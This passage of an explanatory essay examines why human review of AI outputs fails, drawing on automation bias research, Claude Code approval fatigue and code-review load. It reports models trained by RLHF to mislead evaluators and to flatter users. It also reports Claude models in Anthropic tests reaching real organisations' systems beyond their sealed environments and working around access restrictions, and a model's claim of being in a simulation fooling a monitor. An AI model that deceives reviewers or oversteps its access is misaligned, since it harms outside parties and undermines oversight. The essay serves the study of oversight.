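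A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with little time can't check long references either. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice and presented its set-up as standard practice. The critics have the better case on that point. Still, a manager who approves summaries without the source file is in much the same position as that reward model, and can only judge whether a summary sounds right.

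The programming result holds up better. The study's code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models still stands. It is much less certain that ordinary training produces models like them, or that the effect would be as large.

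There is other evidence that training for approval can go wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also increased. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's preferences passes through the reward into the model's behaviour, leading it to tell users what they want to hear.

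This has also happened in a released product. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model too agreeable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which it endorsed a user's claim to be God. OpenAI withdrew the update. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has affected real products, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users, not paid evaluators.

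A polished answer is only weak evidence of accuracy. Asking the model "are you sure?" provides little evidence either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model may treat such a question as a sign that its first answer was wrong and abandon that answer even when the person is mistaken. The reviewer then has a second answer but no new evidence about which is correct.

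### A search that started from the wrong assumption

A review can also miss errors because someone decided in advance where errors could be. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

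An AI agent did the searching. Anthropic said in September that it used an agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

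The first review's search included 141,006 transcripts, but that count doesn't show what the search left out. The fourth incident was not in the chosen transcripts, so v was zero, and reading them more carefully would not have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It still assumed that internet access leaves a recognisable sign in the transcript. That is safer than assuming which tests had a connection, and finding the known incidents again was at least a small test of it.

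The words "similar or greater severity" also matter because they exclude milder cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company later disclosed such cases, in which models had submitted real web forms or worked around access restrictions. Anthropic discovered one of them more than two months after it happened. An organisation that reports "no further incidents" should therefore specify where it looked and what it would have counted as an incident.

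A reviewer reading the right transcript can still be misled by the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, on the most serious of the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model under review had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed that model's reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

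This was one incident with an AI reader, and people may react differently. But Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. Their July report stated that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

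## Why trust in the model lowers detection

A reviewer can have the evidence on the screen and still approve a wrong output. In the second version of the retailer's case, the employee approved the mailing although her screen showed the 300 opt-outs. In the detection model, v was 1, but she failed to look, to recognise the problem or to act on it. Trust in the system can make each of these steps less likely.

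Psychologists use two overlapping terms for the effect, automation bias and complacency. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. The employee shows automation bias if she approves the recipients because the software recommended them, and complacency if she stops opening the recipient list after a year without complaints. Neither problem is specific to AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is comparatively old and well known from aviation.

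### Omission and commission errors

In a 1999 paper on people using an automated aid in a simulated flight, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of mistake. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on the system's wrong advice. Suppose an accounts program highlights invoices that look like duplicates. A clerk makes an omission error by paying a duplicate because the program did not highlight it, and a commission error by refusing to pay a genuine invoice because the program did.

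A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham looked for both kinds of error in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set and raised a false alarm in another 14.

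When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without its help to 39% with it. The readers were experienced, with a median of 14 years, according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*.

The false alarms had the opposite effect, and readers made fewer mistakes with the software. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with it and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the software scores each mark, and a low score may reassure readers. In one healthy case with marks scored at 35% and 10%, six readers reported something suspicious without the software and two did with it.

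There were only ten readers, and they always read without help first, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the fall in sensitivity is large, and it matters for approval screens. If a screen that normally shows warnings shows none, a reviewer may assume that something has checked the recipients.

### Attention follows the flags

Laux and Ruschemeier, citing a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, note that researchers often understand automation bias as a lack or misplacement of attention. Attention is limited, so people direct it where they expect it to matter. When a system seems to be handling one part of a job, they turn to the rest. Reviewers can become complacent without deciding to stop checking, and may sincerely believe they are being careful.

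The Nottingham team tracked the readers' eyes and found some support for this. For the cancers that the software had missed, the readers' eyes rested on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without the software, and stayed on each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These reductions of about 6% and 4% are small next to a drop in sensitivity of nearly half. Unless the lost looking time was concentrated on the tumours, the readers probably also found unmarked shadows less suspicious when they used the software.

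The same shift of attention is useful when the flags are right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They were better at telling the two groups apart when software scored the suspicious regions. They also spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

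A reviewer who looks mainly where the software has flagged a problem will therefore do well on the errors the software can find and badly on the others. An average over all cases doesn't show this difference. In the retailer's mailing, a notice that three messages exceed the length limit would draw the employee's attention to those messages and leave her less time to check the recipients.

### The suggestion as a starting point

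People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who starts from a suggestion may look for a reason it could be right and stop once she finds one.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

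| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, because a radiologist could only be right by rejecting the suggestion and choosing the correct category. The rate more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group let over half of the wrong suggestions through. The middle column implies that radiologists replaced 18% to 20% of correct suggestions with wrong ones, which is the false override rate.

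If these rates hold across the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI, and some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway. The Nottingham study includes that comparison, and its result is consistent with this experiment's.

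### Physicians who judged first

If seeing the AI's suggestion biases reviewers towards it, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to an answer first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this remedy on an AI system that was getting worse. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

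Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, and then edited its advice by hand so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

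Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Across both groups, the share of correct answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the advice in the last block was always wrong, so participants caught 58% of the wrong advice in that block. Those who saw the advice first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%.

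The judge-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. But once the AI's reliability had dropped, their final answers were less accurate than their unaided ones, so on balance they gave up correct answers after seeing the advice instead of acting on them. In the detection model, a fell as well as r.

Deferring in this way is less foolish than it sounds. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds, the AI is right about 96%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

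- only the AI is right: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24
- only the physician is right: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

The AI would be right in eight of every nine disagreements, so the physician should usually defer. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, only the AI is right in 12.5% of cases and only the physician is right in 37.5%, so the physician is right in three of every four disagreements. Physicians who make their own judgement first can see when they disagree with the AI, but they also need to know how reliable it currently is to decide whether to defer.

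Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI system's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the last block about 9% of the time, and the two groups did not differ overall. The mismatched picture may also have affected the groups differently. But the result is a good reason not to assume that judging first will protect the reviewer.

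Other radiologists, in a study from Milan, held on to their own opinions more often. They followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Why a good record discourages checking

When a model has a good record, each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose a check takes two minutes and never misses an error. The reviewer spends an average of 40 minutes for each error found if the model gets one output in 20 wrong, but over 33 hours if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. Unless the errors are very harmful, it is sensible to check a better model less.

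The trouble is that reviewers estimate the error rate from the errors they notice:

apparent error rate = true error rate × catch rate

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, the model appears to her to be wrong only 1% of the time. She then has a reason to check less, which lowers the catch rate and makes the model look even better. Customer complaints can break this cycle, but they arrive late and many customers never complain.

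A reviewer who can't see the evidence needed to detect an error will find no errors, however many the model makes. Suppose the retailer's employee has approved 200 mailings without finding a misprint. She has good reason to trust the model's spelling, but she has learned nothing about how it selects recipients, because her checks couldn't have revealed a mistake there. If she trusts the model as a whole, she will trust the recipient list too.

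Experimental evidence is mixed on how quickly a model's record builds trust. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these values themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

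The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or may have examined each table afresh. Three examples may also be too few. The paper cites an earlier study in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. None of these experiments reproduces the experience of approving a model's output every day for a year.

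Warning people about a system may not undo their trust in it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" with a visual search task in 2005. A baggage screener who has looked at hundreds of harmless bags stops searching the next one sooner and needs stronger evidence before calling something a weapon.

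Wolfe has since raised the issue for AI in breast screening. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), he assumes about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have cancer. If software set aside the lowest-risk half of the cases, the rate among the rest would only double to 0.8%, so cancer would still be very rare in the cases radiologists read.

A better language model makes errors rarer in the same way. The figures below are an illustration, not measurements:

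| Model | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors the reviewer stops | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Improved | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Much improved | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |

The improved model makes half as many errors, but more errors reach customers because the reviewer has become less alert. With the much improved model, fewer errors get through even though the reviewer is least alert. A better model can therefore be the safer choice even if its remaining errors are harder to catch. An organisation cannot assume that a reviewer's catch rate on the old model still applies to the new one.

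Software that highlights suspicious items helps people find rare targets, but only when it is accurate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises earlier work in which computer-aided detection reduced the low prevalence effect when it was accurate, but led people to miss more cancers when it was wrong.

The low-prevalence effect was found in studies of image search, and it may not be as strong when people read contracts or check database records. It still matters for interpreting the experiments on wrong advice, because errors in them were very common. The advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, half of the heart sounds and four of the seven emissions tables that counted towards the score. A reviewer who meets one error in 500 outputs may well catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

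### Explanations that persuade

When a model justifies its advice, a reviewer can examine the reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested whether this helps. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 real proposals submitted to a social innovation challenge. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to advance or reject each proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

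Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the choice the model recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased this agreement but did not lead to better decisions. The persuasiveness of the text and its consistency across the judging criteria accounted for much of the agreement.

Evaluators who were given rationales were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, and they rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright (2026) quotes a version of the paper that attributes the problem to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification" in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

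The 2025 abstract states that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, whereas the version that Wright quotes credits the improvement only to recommendations without rationales. In both accounts, adding rationales brought no gain over recommendations alone. The benchmark in Wright's account was also a panel's opinion, and it is not yet known which proposals deserved support.

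Explanations may also discourage people from using knowledge that only they have, even though that knowledge justifies having a person in the loop. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers and saw no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Showing the reasoning increased trust but led participants to use less of their unique knowledge.

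In the retailer example, the model might justify its selection by writing, "These recipients are existing customers who bought something in the past year." That may be true of all 8,000 people, including the 300 who opted out. It makes the selection seem careful without showing whether the mailing is allowed.

### Classifiers and language models

Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns classifiers, which assign an input to a category such as "normal" or "abnormal", rather than generative models, which produce text, images or code. In several experiments, the advice did not come from an AI.

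| Experiment | Advice on the screen | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A category for each mammogram | The researchers, imitating a classifier |
| Nottingham study | Marks on suspicious areas | A commercial image classifier |
| Schlicker and colleagues | "Normal" or "abnormal" | The researchers, imitating a classifier |
| Beck and colleagues | A number from a table | The researchers, imitating a language model's mistakes |
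| Lane and colleagues | Advance or reject, with or without reasons | A language model |

Researchers can use invented advice to study how people respond to something they believe is AI, and they can control the errors in it. But they can't learn from it how often a real system would be wrong, or whether its errors would be as easy to spot.

Fluent text could make automation bias worse, because it can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The task may matter too, because a radiologist can compare a one-word label with her own opinion of the image, but few people write their own version of a report before they read the model's.

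### What distrust costs

Distrust can help reviewers catch more errors. About 1,200 participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. The researchers did not assign attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, although the pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

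Scepticism is not enough when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. The catch rate in the emissions task depended heavily on the type of mistake:

- 82% for a wrong digit;
- about 77% for a value from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions;
- 31% for a value that broke the task's rules on what counts as a company's emissions.

Those rules were at the bottom of every screen, so participants could see the evidence. The reverse problem occurred with one table, where only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggested value. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Because there were so few tables, each percentage may partly reflect one unusually easy or hard case.

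Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort a rejection took. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group rejected fewer suggestions and so accepted more wrong ones. The paper's abstract presents this as a harm, but the group also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who only had to click, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Whether the extra step is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect.

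*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians also frequently dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their own first impressions. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants would have scored 90% by accepting all the AI's advice, but they scored only 81%.

False overrides add up quickly when most outputs are right. The accounts clerk in the first section, for example, left 58 invoices wrong, 18 more than if nobody had reviewed them.

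People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which a second reader reviews the first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

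### When a person and a model do better together

People often do better with AI than without it, even if they sometimes follow its mistakes. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance but also led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases, an example of automation bias.

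Most of these comparisons are with a person working alone. To show that the reviewer adds something, the reviewer and model together must also beat the model alone. In the heart-sound trial, they never beat both the person alone and the model alone. When the AI was 90% reliable, participants did worse than its advice. When it was 60% reliable or less, they did better than the advice but worse than the judge-first group's unaided answers.

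A reviewer is most likely to improve on a good model if she has knowledge the model lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed earlier optimistic work on people checking AI answers with simple methods. They concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

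This applies to general knowledge and skill more than to an organisation's own records. Even a very capable model can't identify who unsubscribed this morning without access to the suppression list. An employee with access to the list can find errors that the model could not have avoided, but only if she still thinks the list is worth checking.

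## How volume and time pressure turn review into approval

A reviewer who thinks the list is worth checking still needs time to open it. Suppose she has to approve 400 items in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 of them, or 24%, even without taking a break.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as an inequality. Review can be thorough only if

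V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. In the example, V × L is 2,000 minutes and C is 480. The organisation needs just over four reviewers and has one.

### What happens to the other 304 items

The reviewer can check 96 items properly and approve the rest unread, or she can skim all 400. Suppose 20 of the 400 are wrong and a full check catches 90% of errors. If she picks her 96 items at random, she stops about four errors on average:

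20 × 0.24 × 0.9 ≈ 4.3

Skimming does better only if a 72-second look catches more than about 22% of errors. It may well catch that share of misspelt names and absurd totals. But if the reviewer needs two minutes to open the suppression list and find a customer, she will never catch an opt-out in 72 seconds. In the detection model, v is still 1 because her procedure includes the list, but l falls to zero because she has no time to check it.

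Time pressure therefore pushes a reviewer to check the standard characteristics, which she can judge in seconds. She might do better to spend her time on the 96 riskiest items, if she can identify them without opening them. Either way, the records will list 400 approvals under her name.

Patent offices provide some evidence that less time makes review worse. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner is allowed for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This happens even though the examiner has more experience than before.

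### Why approval is the cheaper decision

A rushed reviewer tends to err towards approval, because approving takes one click. To reject an item, she has to write a reason, explain it to the colleague who is waiting, and check the corrected version later. If this takes ten minutes, one rejection uses up the time she needs to review eight other items.

The consequences of the two decisions also reach her at different speeds. A sales manager whose mailing is late will complain the same afternoon, while a customer who had opted out may just delete the email. Even a little extra work can matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer values if they had to type in the right one.

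Rejecting an AI agent's work can also mean starting the review again. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so they feel they have to reread everything. With two rounds of corrections, a five-minute review becomes fifteen minutes, plus the time spent explaining what was wrong.

The easiest decision for a reviewer can be the harsher one. If a model recommends refusing a claim, she approves its output by signing the refusal, while paying the claim takes extra work.

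### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported on such a case at Cigna, a large US health insurer. A system called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and selected mismatches for denial. Company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

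At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. In that time, they could have read 1,200 files, or 0.4%, at five minutes each. Reading every file would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, that it doesn't use AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also said that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The distinction is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna denies may still have to pay the bill.

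The first part of the reply leaves it unclear why doctors were involved. If comparing two codes settles whether Cigna should pay, then PxDx is a deterministic check and a doctor's signature adds nothing. If the decision requires medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to exercise it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

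### Permission prompts

Software teams provide more precise measurements because their tools record every approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every command and file change. A long task could produce dozens of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

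Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so neither figure proves that users are approving prompts without reviewing them.

A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. The software vendor Hyrax summarises Anthropic's results:

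| Who decided | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated classifier | 937 | 89% |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If the later commands were as easy to recognise as the earlier ones, then over a single session the testers became less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command.

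Anthropic used such results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The catch rates also don't measure how many harmless commands the classifier would block. But the human result is poor even without the comparison, and the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people stopped reading.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. That is plausible, because a plan comes once and covers many steps. But the two rejection rates can't be compared directly, since developers may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, while a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

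Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

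One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but switches back to approving each item when the agent comments on other teams' code on his behalf. This is a sensible use of limited attention if he is right about which work can harm others. Interrupting works well for stopping an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it can't restore a database that the agent deleted before anyone noticed.

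In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier decides which actions may go ahead. This mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026).

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the shared code, and the changes take effect when somebody merges it.

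*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, an average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

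The company coped mainly by having software review the code. AI tools had reviewed about 19% of pull requests and now reviewed about 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give approximate counts:

| Human review | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
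|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the number approved without comment almost tripled. These counts don't show how many of the silent approvals were rubber-stamping. However, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

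Thorough review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests recovered, but only because more of them had no written human comment.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

The company's code did not obviously get worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it was 91% before and 85% after. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share than before.

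The merge rate is almost useless as a measure of review quality, because it depends on the reviewers' decisions. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would stay high. The fall to 85% could mean that reviewers became stricter, or that developers abandoned more experiments once an agent could produce them with little effort.

Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after review. But a faulty change leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. A developer may prefer to write a correction, especially when an AI tool can draft one in minutes. Bug fixes per developer rose about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. Without access to the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

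They tested this indirectly. In the week after an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But developers were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test is coarse, because about 45% of pull requests were followed by a bug fix in that time anyway, and fixes counted whether or not they concerned the same code.

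Flat revert rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have risen if the thinner review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product. They are weaker evidence about security holes, code that is hard to maintain, or faults that take a year to appear. They also don't explain why quality held up. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. To tell which, the company would have needed to know its human reviewers' catch rate before the mandate.

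This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and others may have more slack.

### Less comment on more code

Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier level on those pull requests and to 36% on pull requests with signs of AI use.

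Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much. Reviewers may therefore have written roughly 1.3 times as many comments (2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3), spread over nearly three times the code. Comments per line could also have fallen without any loss of attention, if AI tools write longer code that needs less correction. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a sign of reduced attention and use it to argue for a new kind of audit, but accept that such figures can't show whether anybody understood the code.

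Human review was rarest for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of that drop reflects a change in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40% in a fixed group of projects.

Projects also differ in how they treat AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in its open-source sample, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, AI-authored pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from the first review to a decision.

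OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, not survey results. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, so reviewers would have a great deal to read.

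### How developers save time

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show what developers do when they can't read everything. Besides relying on passing tests, they used three other shortcuts:

- **Checking the plan.** They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- **Spot checks.** They glanced at summaries, file names or the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
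- **Trust in unfamiliar territory.** They accepted the agent's work when they didn't know enough to judge it.

Each of these shortcuts replaces the code with something quicker to read, and so hides a particular kind of error. A plan can't show where the agent departed from it. An agent's summary may leave out a file it deleted. Tests are a stronger substitute, and one developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That could work where the tests cover everything that matters. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

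The last shortcut can feel like careful review. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". In the detection model, this developer had looked at all the evidence, but r, the chance of recognising an error, was probably low. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar material may well make some of the same ones.

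Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine, not as laziness. They interviewed only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Developers who delegate longer tasks probably have even more reason to take shortcuts.

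The developers also found review slower because they hadn't written the code. One wanted to change a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the program worked.

### Losing the skill to review

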